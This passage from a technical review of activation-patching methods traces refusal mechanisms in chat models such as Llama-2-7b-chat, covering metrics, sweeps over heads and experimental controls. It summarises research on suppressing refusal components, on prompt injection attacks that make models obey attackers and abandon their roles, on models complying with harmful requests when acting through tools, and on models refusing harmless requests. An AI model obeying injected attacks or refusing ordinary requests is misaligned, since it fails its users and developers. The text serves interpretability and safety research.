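| Average over harmless prompts | c̄ | d + (c − c̄) | Erases the details of this prompt |
| Average over equal numbers of both | c̄ + d/2 | d/2 + (c − c̄) | Leaves half of the difference in place |
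| Zero | 0 | d + c | Removes everything the component does |

Only the matched prompt isolates d. Interpretability papers often call this option "resample ablation", a name that also covers unmatched replacements. Replacing the activation with zero needs no second prompt, and it can expose a component that acts the same way on every request. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. The paper therefore repeats its main experiments with averages. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists a further option, optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with a learned constant. This is usually the constant that harms the model's predictions least, so finding it requires an optimisation for each component.

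The table also shows why patching and ablation can disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised one-block model that the effect of patching a component depends on the contrast between the two prompts (d in the table), while the effect of removing it depends on its contribution in the base run. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. Patching and ablation can disagree about redundant components, such as the parallel heads that can each trigger a refusal alone.

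Noise works differently, because the experimenter adds it to the input. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing a few tokens with similar ones. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, where it nearly vanished. The two methods also picked out different heads in the name-completion task. Heads that normally gave the right name 58 per cent of their attention split it under noise, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the heads that influence them recovered the model's full preference for the right name after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training. They do not call the results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave the sharper peak.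 Noise has a further problem in studies of refusal, because a prompt with noise on the word "bomb" is a garbled request, and the model's reaction to it is weak evidence of how the model treats a harmless one.

Matched activations can also leave the model in an unusual state, since the patched activation and those in the rest of the model come from different prompts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for models that score answers during training, checks for this by measuring how far the patched activation lies from the normal range, allowing for how activations usually vary together. A distant activation is probably harmless if it has little effect, but the experimenter should distrust a large effect because the activation may have set off an unrelated mechanism.

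### First-token probability

The easiest measure of refusal to compute is the probability that the first answer token is a refusal opening such as "Sorry". Its main weakness is saturation, meaning that a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the token's logit changes a lot relative to the others.

Let x be the log-odds of complying, so that the compliance probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose a patch raises x by 2. If x starts at −6, p rises from 0.0025 to 0.018. If x starts at −1, p rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The change in log-odds is the same in both cases, but the second change in probability is about 30 times as large. This is because the slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0025 at p = 0.0025.

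Chat models refuse plainly harmful requests with probability close to 1, so a necessity experiment usually starts where the probability curve is flat. A component may shift the log-odds of refusal substantially and still barely change the probability. Saturation also distorts averages over prompts, because most of the change in probability comes from the few pairs on which the model is undecided. The average effect then describes those pairs more than the clear refusals.

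A probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 with two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. After they changed one name in the prompt, the model gave the original correct answer an average probability of 0.03, so patching in a head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which put the lower threshold at −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they instead measured the difference between the logits of the two names. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They then missed both heads using probability but could still detect them using the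 logit difference.

Refusal has the same problem. In the constructed cases A and B, the model complies with the harmful prompt with probability 0.04. Removing the contribution of a component that favours compliance can therefore lower Y by at most 0.04, while removing that of a component that promotes refusal can raise Y by up to 0.96. A sweep that ranks components by their effect on Y will find those that promote refusal but overlook those that favour compliance.

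Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to six billion parameters, patched only from the clean run into the corrupted one, and did not study refusal. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) later tested how much the measure matters, although it did not repeat the comparison of probability with logit difference. It compared the effects of removing groups of heads with those of removing control groups. Removing one group in Pythia 1B raised the model's average prediction error by a barely notable 1.95 standard deviations relative to the controls, but lowered the logit of the target token by 52.5. In OLMo 1B, the change in prediction error was 36 standard deviations, partly because the controls varied little. The paper recommends reporting several measures, checking first that they all move in the expected direction, and then giving most weight to the target logit.

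### First-token logit difference

The logit difference is the model's score for a refusal token minus its score for a compliance token:

LD = logit(refusal token) − logit(compliance token)

The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by dividing their exponentials by a shared total. That total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logit difference is LD = ln[P(refusal token)/P(compliance token)]. LD has no upper or lower limit, and an intervention that shifts it by 2 is measured as 2 whatever the starting value. If these two tokens were the only possible openings, the compliance probability would be Y = 1/(1 + e^LD). LD rises and Y falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse, so a component that promotes refusal has positive S and N when measured in LD and negative S and N when measured in Y.

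Subtraction also removes effects that the two tokens share. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the scores of all names. This head affects the probability of the right name without helping the model choose between names, and subtraction cancels its effect. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring differences. In a study of refusal, subtraction would cancel the effect of a component that makes every ordinary sentence opening more likely.

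*Beyond Shallow Alignment* divides the change in logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs. It copies harmless activations into harmful runs, so the result equals N/TE in logit-difference units. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully recovered the behaviour on the harmless prompt. The signs of the unpatched logit differences can also be used to filter prompt pairs. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), the logit difference should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. For refusal, the experimenter would keep only pairs with a positive logit difference on the harmful prompt and a negative one on the harmless prompt.

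The weak point of this measure is the choice of tokens. Frank scored each head by its direct contribution to the output, comparing a fixed set of refusal tokens with the first meaningful token of the model's own answer to the harmless prompt. Frank then replaced that answer token with "The" for every prompt. The rankings over all heads stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.98, but only two of the top five heads remained in the top five. Changing one token could therefore change the results of an experimenter who reports only the strongest components.

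Experimenters can combine the logits of several refusal openings, but averaging them can make refusal look far less likely than it is. If "Sorry" has a logit of 10 and a rarer refusal token has a logit of 0, the average is 5. Adding the exponentials and then taking the logarithm gives 10.00005, which reflects the probability that the answer begins with either token. Doing the same for the compliance openings and subtracting one result from the other gives a logit difference between the two sets. Some tokens, such as "I", belong in neither set because they can begin both a refusal ("I can't help with that") and a compliant answer ("I'd be happy to help").

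The measure doesn't work for polite refusals. An answer that begins "That's an interesting question" may go on to decline or comply, so its first token doesn't show whether it is a refusal. *Beyond Patching* also scores only the first token of longer answers, but its answers include country names, where the first token usually identifies the rest. A patch may also make some third token the most likely, for example by disrupting the model so badly that it starts with nonsense, and the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" can still stay the same. Reporting the total probability of all the chosen tokens reveals this problem. Another safeguard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change favoured refusal.

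In reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse comes even later. Two of the fine-tuned models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* wrote a block of reasoning before every answer, whether the question was harmful or harmless, and the experimenters had to remove it to tell refusals from compliance. In such a model, the first token only starts the reasoning. Refusal can be measured at the first token after the block, but by then the two runs contain different reasoning of different lengths, so their token positions no longer match.

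### Log-likelihood of a fixed continuation

Instead of one token, an experimenter can score a short piece of text. Frank lets the model answer the harmless prompt, saves the first part of its answer, and then measures how likely the model finds the same words after each prompt. The model reads the saved words one by one and assigns a probability to each, whatever it would have written itself. The score is the average of −ln P over the tokens of the continuation, and a higher value means a less likely text. With ℓ for this score, h for a head and an arrow for a patch,

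N = ℓ(harmful) − ℓ(harmful; h ← harmless)

S = ℓ(harmless; h ← harmful) − ℓ(harmless)

Both effects are positive if the head's activation from the harmful run makes the harmless answer less likely. Frank averages each effect over the pairs, then divides by the average gap between the unpatched runs. The calculation doesn't use a refusal token, so there is no need to choose one, and the score depends on more than the first word.

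However, the measure also depends on the topic of the request. An answer about making a pie is unlikely after a request about a bomb, even if the model is willing to help with the bomb, because it answers the wrong question. The gap between the runs would therefore be positive even in a model that never refuses, and a head that carries the topic could score highly on both S and N. One remedy is to score a standard refusal and a standard opening that agrees to help, both worded to suit either request, and take the difference. The result then depends on the exact wording of both texts.

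Longer texts add less information than their length suggests. Once the context contains several words of a compliant answer, the model usually assigns high probability to the next ones too, so most of the evidence about refusal is near the start. Scoring each token separately shows where the preference changes.

### Refusals in generated answers

Only generated answers show directly whether the model refuses, but they take much more compute than a first-token measure. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, so patching each of them on 120 pairs takes 138,240 runs in one direction. A first-token measure needs only those runs, while generating a 200-token answer adds 199 model steps to each. Each answer also counts only as a refusal or not. With 120 answers and a refusal rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a head that shifts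 the rate by one point.

The simplest way to label answers is string matching, which searches them for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The labels are reproducible, but the method misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases, and it can label an answer a refusal when it apologises and then helps. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* states that its own list is incomplete, and cites a check in which string matching came close to the judgements of three human annotators on two sets of harmless prompts.

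A model judge can read the whole answer, but it must be set up to detect refusal rather than harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* measured a fine-tuned Gemma model's answers to harmless requests in two ways. String matching counted 36.0 per cent as refusals, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged 0.0 per cent. LlamaGuard-3 detects harmful text, and a refusal to answer a harmless question contains none. For the untuned base model, LlamaGuard-3 gave the higher figure, 3.2 per cent against 0.4 per cent for string matching. Base models do not phrase their refusals in the standard way, so string matching could have missed some.

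Judges that do look for refusal can agree well. *Which Words a Model Fears* used two judges to measure the effect of rewording harmful requests, and their estimates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in each of the five models. Model judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people. Frank used a majority vote of three model judges and then had people label a sample of the answers. Correcting the automated figures with the human labels raised the overall refusal rate from 4.7 to 7.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 57.9 to 69.7 per cent in Phi-4-mini. The three judges disagreed mostly over neighbouring categories, such as refusal and evasion.

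Human raters also disagree about such answers. In another part of Frank's study, two raters read the same 120 answers to political questions, and one counted 22 refusals while the other counted 44. A conservative automated rule found nine, all of which both raters had also marked. An experimenter should therefore decide before labelling whether an evasive answer counts as a refusal, hide from the raters which answers came from patched runs, and report how often the raters agreed.

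### A reasonable default

No single measure is both sensitive enough for a sweep and close enough to behaviour to support a conclusion, so it makes sense to use three in turn. The sweep should use the logit difference between a set of refusal openings and a set of compliance openings, on matched prompts of equal length. This measure needs only one run per patch, does not saturate, and can reveal components that work against refusal. The openings should come from the model's own answers, and the experimenter should repeat the ranking of components with at least one other choice of tokens. For models that reason before answering or decline politely, a pair of fixed continuations is a better starting point.

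The results should also include changes in the compliance probability Y, alongside its unpatched values. Patching a component can lower the logit difference from 12 to 8, which shows that the component has an effect. But Y barely changes, because the model still refuses almost every time.

The last step is to generate answers with the most promising patches in place, label them automatically, and have people check a sample. Internal scores cannot replace this step. Frank compared human refusal labels with the change in an internal score in 96 cases from five intervention conditions. The score was the projection of the residual stream onto a direction that separates sensitive from ordinary prompts. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions, but −0.09, with a wide margin of error, after Frank removed the differences between conditions. The score therefore did little to predict which individual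 prompts the model would refuse.

Generated answers can also change between identical runs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* ran the same model twice with the same settings and no random sampling, and the answers to 18 of 256 harmless prompts still changed from refusal to compliance. The experimenter should therefore run the unpatched model at least twice to measure this variation. If a patch changes no more answers than a repeat run does, the generated answers provide no evidence that the patch affected refusal.

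## A worked sweep over layers, positions and heads

*Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023) used much of this default in an early experiment on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. The experiment swept the model's residual stream for places that carry refusal, then narrowed the search to six attention heads. Arditi and Obeso presented the results as preliminary, and the model is now several generations old. But the experiment is small enough to follow from start to finish, and researchers have since tested parts of it on other models.

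### Prompts and padding

Every request had the form "Tell me how to make a {object}". Arditi and Obeso filled in 16 harmful objects, such as a bomb, a gun or a virus, and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie, a sandwich or a teddy bear. They scored each run by the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the last position, and this score separated the two sets cleanly before any patching. They copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones, so their patches measure the sufficiency effect S.

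Because the objects differ in their number of tokens, Arditi and Obeso added filler tokens at the start of the shorter prompts so that the last token of every object had the same position. The full stop and the chat-template tokens then line up too, but the words before the object may not. If each word is one token, "bear" in "a teddy bear" lines up with "bomb" in "a bomb", and "teddy" lines up with "a", so a patch at that earlier position replaces the activation at one word with the activation at an unrelated word. Leong and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. They built a separate dataset for each model because tokenizers differ.

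### Running the sweep

The experimenter patches the residual stream at each layer l and position i in turn and records the logit difference. Dividing the change by the gap between the unpatched runs gives the normalised effect S/TE:

score(l, i) = [LD(patched) − LD(harmless)] / [LD(harmful) − LD(harmless)]

Each LD is an average over the prompt pairs. The scores form a grid of layers by positions, which researchers usually plot as a heat map.

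Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, and the padded prompts have about 20 positions. With 16 pairs, the sweep takes 32 × 20 × 16 = 10,240 patched runs, plus 32 unpatched runs. Each run takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt, without generating text. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, one run takes about 280 billion operations and the whole sweep about 3 × 10¹⁵. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in half a minute, although overheads make real sweeps slower.

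The compute needed for a sweep rises quickly as the components get smaller. Nanda (2023) points out in *Attribution Patching* that a patch can cover anything from the residual stream at one position across all layers to a single neuron. The table gives the compute needed for several sweeps of Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 heads in each layer.

| What the sweep patches | Places | Runs with 16 pairs |
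|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer and position | 640 | 10,240 |
| Attention and MLP outputs separately, every layer and position | 1,280 | 20,480 |
| Single heads, every layer and position | 20,480 | 327,680 |
| Single heads, six layers at one position | 192 | 3,072 |

Patching the residual stream first, and then patching heads only where that had an effect, therefore takes much less compute than patching every head everywhere. The same code can patch both the residual stream and the heads. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.patching*, the documentation of a software library for such experiments, describes a general function that takes a list of places, each identified by layer, position and, where needed, head. The function replaces the activation at each place and computes the experimenter's chosen measure.

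### Testing the code

A buggy patching script can still produce a plausible heat map. Two tests whose correct results are known in advance catch many of these bugs.

To test the patching script, the experimenter copies activations from the base run back into the same run and checks that the logits stay the same, apart from rounding. If the script stores the output of layer 5 but writes it into layer 6, or mixes up the prompts in a batch, the logits change. The test can't detect a script that reads and writes at the same wrong position, because copying an activation onto itself has no effect at any position.

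Patching the residual stream at every position after any single layer must reproduce the source run's output, since the later layers receive no other activations. But padding can make correct code fail this check. The attention mask stops heads from reading padding tokens, and the patched run keeps the base prompt's mask. If the base prompt has more padding than the source prompt, that mask hides tokens that the source run used. Starting with two prompts of equal length avoids this problem.

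The match also covers only the first answer token. When the model generates later tokens, its heads attend to the prompt in every layer, and in the layers before the patch, the prompt's activations still come from the base prompt.

If the two prompts differ in a single token, as "bomb" and "pie" do, the scores in several parts of the map are also known in advance:

| Place of the patch | Required score | Reason |
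|---|---|---|
| Any position before the object | 0 | The two prompts are identical up to there |
| The object token, before the first layer | 1 | The patch is equivalent to typing the other object |
| The last position, after the last layer | 1 | The model computes the first answer token from this vector alone |
| Any other position, after the last layer | 0 | No later layer can read it |

Elsewhere the scores usually lie between 0 and 1, because the output of a patched run typically falls between the outputs of the two unpatched runs (Heimersheim and Nanda). A score far outside this range is a reason to check the code, but it can also be real if other components push the output in the opposite direction from the patched one.

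### Three regions of the map

Arditi and Obeso's map had high scores in three regions. One was in the early layers at the object token, where a patch replaces the model's representation of "pie" with that of "bomb", so the run continues much as if the user had asked about a bomb. Another was in the late layers at the last position, where the model has almost finished computing its first answer token and the patch copies the result across. Neither region is specific to refusal. Any two prompts that differ in one word and lead to different answers would produce both, because each region contains a layer and position where the score has to be 1.

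The authors found the remaining region more surprising. It covered layers 5 to 15 at a single position in Llama 2's chat template, the opening bracket of the tag that ends the user's message. The tag is short and enclosed in square brackets, and the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

To see what the signal did, Arditi and Obeso generated an answer to the pie request with the residual stream patched at the bracket in layer 9. The model refused to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item" and warned that making a pie without proper training could be dangerous. The patch transferred the refusal from the harmful run but not the topic. This can happen because the patch doesn't change the activations at the word "pie", and later positions can still attend to them.

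The limits of the region fit a simple account in which information moves from the object to the bracket and then to later positions. Before layer 5, little of it has reached the bracket, so patching there has little effect. After layer 15, the relevant information has already reached later positions, so patching the bracket comes too late. A low score in the late layers can therefore occur even if the bracket's activations differ between the two runs, because the first answer token no longer depends on that difference.

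### From the residual stream to six heads

*Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) cautions that a patch to the residual stream can show where information matters but not which component put it there. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend moving from coarse patches to finer ones. The finest is path patching, which lets a patch to one component affect only one chosen later component, so the experimenter can test whether the first acts directly on the second.

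Arditi and Obeso then patched individual components at the bracket instead of the residual stream. They found that attention outputs in layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of the effect there, as expected for information that comes from another position.

They then patched single heads in these layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies a different behaviour, explains that such a patch should replace a head's output rather than its inputs, because in many newer models several heads share some of their inputs and patching those would alter them all.

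Arditi and Obeso found six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that scored above 0.005, a threshold they chose. If their scores use the scale from 0 to 1 given above, a head could qualify by closing just over half a per cent of the gap between the harmless and harmful runs. A slightly different threshold could have given a longer or shorter list.

When Arditi and Obeso patched all six heads together at the bracket, the model replied that it was happy to help with the pie but could not provide a recipe with illegal ingredients such as drugs, and then suggested some classic pies. It clearly refused only when they doubled the patched outputs, and even then it went on to give general baking tips. With the same doubling, it refused to explain how to make a fishing rod, a quilt or a poem. It also declined to help with a teddy bear, saying that creating a living being requires expertise and love.

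Doubling a patch strengthens it but also adds a term unrelated to the difference between a bomb and a pie. Suppose again that a head outputs c on the harmless prompt and c + d on the harmful one. An ordinary patch changes its output by d. A doubled patch changes it from c to 2c + 2d, which is a change of 2d + c. An experimenter could leave out the extra c by setting the output to c + 2d. In this case c probably didn't cause the refusals, because adding an averaged version of d to the residual stream also made the model refuse harmless requests. But the heads did not produce the doubled outputs on any of the prompts, so the clear refusals do not measure S.

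### Enough for refusal but not needed

In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether suppressing the six heads would make the model answer requests it normally refuses. The authors replied that they had tried this on harmful requests, both by patching in the heads' outputs from a harmless run and by ablating the heads, and that the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the heads appear to be sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because other pathways can also trigger it.

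This matches constructed case B, where S is large and N is close to zero. But the reply describes only the model's answers. Suppressing the heads may have lowered the logit difference noticeably, but not enough to change an answer. The word "sufficient" may also be too strong, since the ordinary patch to the six heads produced a hedged answer and only the doubled patch produced clear refusals.

### What later work has and has not confirmed

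Later experiments support the map better than they support the list of heads. *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, a personal blog post, repeats the sweep on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its author first used the original objects, but had trouble interpreting the results because some objects took several tokens, and so switched to single-token objects. The map again had high scores at the object token and at the last position, with a further signal in layers 8 to 15.

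In the Gemma models, though, this signal was at the full stop right after the object. The Llama prompts also had a full stop there, but the signal that Arditi and Obeso singled out was one token later, at the bracket. The Gemma result is closer to the finding in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that models construct refusal mainly at the token after the harmful phrase. The signal's position may therefore depend on the model.

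Leong and colleagues provide independent evidence that the template matters in Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the six models in which they compared patches to the request with patches to the template. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports a related pattern in a model that can reason before it answers. When reasoning is turned off, the template contains an empty span where the reasoning would go, and certain heads attend strongly to that span on harmful requests. Disabling these heads lowered the refusal rate more than disabling random heads did. The most influential ones were in the lower layers, as in the Llama experiment.

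The evidence for a small set of refusal heads is weaker. In a preliminary check, Arditi and Obeso tried other prompt templates and found four heads that appeared with every template. At the same threshold of 0.005, the replication found 11 heads in Gemma rather than six, and attention outputs alone did not fully restore refusal. Adding the heads' contribution made the 9-billion-parameter model refuse only when the contribution was multiplied by more than 26, and did not make the smaller model refuse at all.

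Frank measured both S and N for selected heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs and the likelihood of a fixed continuation. In each model, one head in an intermediate layer had the strongest combination of the two effects among the heads tested. Disabling it weakened most of the later heads that Frank checked, which suggests that it helps to start a process that those heads amplify. But its own effects were small:

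| Model | S as a share of the gap | N as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34% | 1.13% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.31% | 3.37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.34% | 8.45% |

In a first test on Phi-4-mini's generated answers, disabling this head left all 30 refusals in place. Intervening on a much larger group of heads reduced the number of refusals but did not eliminate them. Frank's results also show that narrowing a search too early can miss important heads. In Qwen3-8B, the head with the strongest combined effect ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output, so a search that kept only the top heads on that measure would have discarded it.

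*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched the activations of single heads in a Llama model from prompts it answered into prompts it refused, and counted how often the refusal disappeared. The few reversals came from late layers, where two heads each reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. Patching 15 heads one at a time reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The paper concludes that refusal is distributed over many components, but the design also makes reversals rare. It tests whether a single head is necessary, so it can miss a head that contributes to refusal if other heads do the same job. It also patches only the last position, so it would miss heads that write to an earlier template token, as the six in Llama-2-7b-chat do.

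Larger groups of heads can be necessary in some models. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) ranked heads by their importance for safety and found that Vicuna-7B complied with more harmful requests as the experimenters disabled more of the top-ranked heads. This contrasts with the reply about Llama-2-7b-chat, but the two experiments used different models and chose heads differently. After their 2023 work on heads, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied a direction in the residual stream instead and tested it in 13 chat models, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

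To explain their map, Arditi and Obeso also hypothesized that the early layers represent the task, the early-to-middle layers compute whether it is harmful, and later layers combine the two to write the answer. Zhao and colleagues found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal in three models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. Strong refusal signals at the last template token appeared only in the later layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, but early in the other two models. The late appearance of refusal signals in Llama-2-7b-chat is consistent with the signal at the bracket coming before the refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* links detecting heads to refusing heads, which fits the same order.

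It is less certain that the patch changed the model's judgement of whether pies are harmful, as Arditi and Obeso suggested. Zhao and colleagues separated judgement from refusal by adding a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, with "No" as the correct answer for a harmless one. The model began to answer "Certainly" when they shifted its activations towards those typical of harmful requests, but generally kept answering "No" when they shifted them towards those typical of refused requests. A model can therefore move towards refusing a request without treating it as harmful. The refusals that describe pies as dangerous don't show which happened in Llama-2-7b-chat, because a model that has started to refuse will usually give a reason. Adding the same question to the pie request while patching the six heads would be a more direct test.

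## What a large effect shows, and the controls it needs

Suppose a sweep finds that copying one head's activation from the bomb prompt into the pie run makes the model much more likely to refuse. This shows that changing this activation, on these prompts, changes this measure of refusal. The head may compute refusal, meaning that it uses information about the request to determine whether the model should decline. But at least three other explanations predict the same large effect, and each needs its own control.

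| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The component carries the topic, and something later reacts to the topic | Swap activations between prompts that differ in topic but not in harm |
| The component passes on a decision that earlier layers made | Compare a patch of the component's own output with a patch of everything that reaches it |
| Any disturbance of this size would do the same | Insert noise or an unrelated activation, and patch other components of similar size |

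### Replacement controls

Overwriting an activation can disrupt a model, which may then stop complying for reasons unrelated to refusal. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested for this in a study of prompt injection, where an attacker's text tells a model to abandon the role its developer assigned. They gave 300 queries, some of them attacks, to five models playing a customer service agent. Whenever a model obeyed an attack, they reran the prompt and replaced one layer's residual stream at the last prompt token with its average over runs in which the model had resisted. The flip rate is the share of these reruns in which the model resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the flip rate was low up to layer 18 and peaked at about 92 per cent at layer 24.

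They then repeated the patch with other replacements: the average over ordinary questions, the average over runs in which the model had obeyed, and random noise of matched size. In some of the tests, they made the noise by adding a random vector to the average over obeying runs. The vector's length equaled the distance from that average to the resistant average, so the noise moved the activation just as far but in an arbitrary direction. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3-4B on three sets of attacks.

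| Attacks and layer | Resistant average | Ordinary questions | Obeying average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised as stories or role play, layer 30 | 96.5% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From two public collections, layer 24 | 12.2% | not reported | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Hidden in retrieved documents, layer 36 | 43.3% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

In the last row, noise flipped just as many answers as the patch did, so we can't learn anything about resistance from the 43.3 per cent. The 12.2 per cent in the row above is better evidence, although it is smaller, because it is about eleven times what noise achieved. In the first row, substituting the average over ordinary questions flipped 42.1 per cent of the answers. Ordinary questions contain no attack, so this replacement may work simply by erasing the attack, which could also account for part of the 96.5 per cent.

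Controls can also change which layers look important. On attacks from another collection, patching in the resistant average flipped 69.6 per cent of answers at layer 24 and 60.9 per cent at the last layer. Patching in noise flipped only 13.0 per cent at layer 24, but the same 60.9 per cent at the last layer. Without the noise control, a broad range of layers would have looked important, although the effect at the last layer was no more than a generic disturbance.

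Noise is a weak control on its own, because it rarely resembles an activation the model produces. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-4B's residual stream, a random vector typically has about 2 per cent of its length along any given direction, so it can easily miss the few directions that later layers respond to. Wen and colleagues also patched only an eight-dimensional part of the activation, which flipped 85.7 per cent of answers, while a random eight-dimensional part with matched energy still flipped 38.1 per cent. Noise can also change the model's behaviour. In a separate test on prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed, noise lowered the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.15.

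A better control for matched prompts is an activation from another prompt of the same class. For example, the experimenter copies the head's activation from "Tell me how to make a lamp" into the pie run. If this also makes the model refuse, some of the original sufficiency effect S came from the swap itself.

### Topic and position

Swapping lamp for pie also tests the topic explanation, since the topic changes while both requests stay harmless. If the effect on refusal is small, a change of topic in general does not explain the head's influence, but particular topics, such as explosives, still could. The experimenter therefore also needs pairs like "make a bomb" and "spot a bomb", which share a topic but differ in harm.

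Wen and colleagues controlled for prompt content in the same test on prompts with mixed outcomes. At layer 24, replacing the activation with the average from resisted prompts raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93, while the average from obeyed prompts left it almost unchanged at 0.54. A prompt's last activation is the same whichever answer the model then samples, so the replacements had to come from other prompts, which may have differed in content. The researchers therefore also used a replacement from a resisted prompt with matched content. This raised the probability to 0.87, which is better evidence that the content of the source prompts did not produce the effect.

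Averaging over many topics can also hide an effect. The attacks in retrieved documents covered 300 topics, so the resistant average contained little that was specific to resisting. In a smaller set of these attacks, the set's own average flipped only 15.9 per cent of answers at layer 24. An average from direct attacks, which isolated the difference between resisting and obeying more cleanly, flipped 95.5 per cent at the same layer.

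Another control keeps the layer fixed and changes the position patched. Pola and Balasubramanian (*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, 2025) gave three Llama models short records, such as one listing a glyph as "sigma" and a fruit as "orange", followed by an instruction naming the field to return. The two prompts in a pair differed only in that field name. Patching the residual stream at the field name often changed the answer in the early layers. Patching the same number of tokens in the record, whose text was identical in both prompts, never changed the answer in any layer.

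This control can't rule out effects of token position and general attention patterns, which was its intended purpose. The record comes before the instruction, so its activations are identical in both runs, like those of a template's opening tokens, and copying them from one run to the other has no effect however the model works. The control is still a useful check on the code. A script that reads and writes at the same wrong position passes the test of copying a run onto itself, but it fails this control if the wrong position is the field name.

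Testing whether position matters requires patching a token that has the same text in both prompts but different activations, so it must come after the point where the prompts diverge. In a refusal experiment, the other chat-template tokens can be used. If patching any of them has the same effect as patching the token under study, the effect is not specific to that token's position.

### Computing and relaying

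Patching a place in the model can have a large effect even if the model computes nothing relevant there, because the signal passes through that place. Two of the three regions in the map of Llama-2-7b-chat had to contain high scores for this reason. Wen and colleagues checked whether layer 24 was such a place by patching its parts separately. When they replaced the entire residual stream after the layer, 90.5 per cent of answers flipped, compared with 21.4 per cent when they replaced either the layer's attention output alone or its MLP output alone. They concluded that the signal mostly arrives from earlier layers, and call layer 24 a leverage point rather than the place where the model first computes the decision. Since the effects of separate patches need not add up, patching both outputs together would have been a more direct test.

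The low flip rates that Wen and colleagues found in the early layers also need careful interpretation. They patched only the last token of the prompt, and information that decides the answer may still be elsewhere at that depth. In the Llama experiments with records and field names, for example, Pola and Balasubramanian found that patching the field name changed many answers up to a certain layer and hardly any after it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token had almost no effect until shortly after that layer. Wen and colleagues might likewise have found large effects in the early layers if they had patched the attack's tokens.

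The distinction between computing and relaying is a matter of degree for a single head, because every head moves information from one position to another. One way to test it is to use requests whose harmfulness doesn't match the model's response, such as the harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues' models answered and the harmless ones they refused. A head that passes on harmfulness should have similar outputs on all the harmful requests, while the outputs of a head that helps to form the refusal should depend on whether the model refuses. If a head's inputs vary with harmfulness but its output varies with refusal, the claim that it computes something about refusal is much stronger.

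### Other components and other settings

A head may also look important only because it adds a long vector to the residual stream or sits close to the output. Such components can have large effects whatever information they carry. Most randomly chosen components have little effect, so beating a random group is weak evidence unless the group is matched on vector length and depth.

To study how refusal depends on the setting, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with software tools they could call, such as one for sending email. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1 per cent of the requests in conversation but only 9.6 per cent when told to act through the tools. The fall was smallest in Gemma-4-12B, from 93.5 to 78.0 per cent. They used a model to judge the written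 answers in conversation but searched the output for tool calls in the tool setting, so the difference in measurement may explain part of the gap.

The models had not lost track of which requests were harmful. In both settings, the activations still separated harmful from benign requests fairly well, along the line between the two averages. Rodríguez and colleagues call a request's position along this line its harm projection, and they tested whether the same neurons produce it in both settings:

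1. On one part of the requests, they measured how much each neuron in four late MLP layers contributed to the difference between harmful and benign requests, once in conversation and once with tools.
2. They formed one group of the neurons whose contribution was larger with tools by the widest margin, and another group of those for which it was larger in conversation.
3. They drew a random control group with the same spread over layers and the same spread of total contribution sizes.
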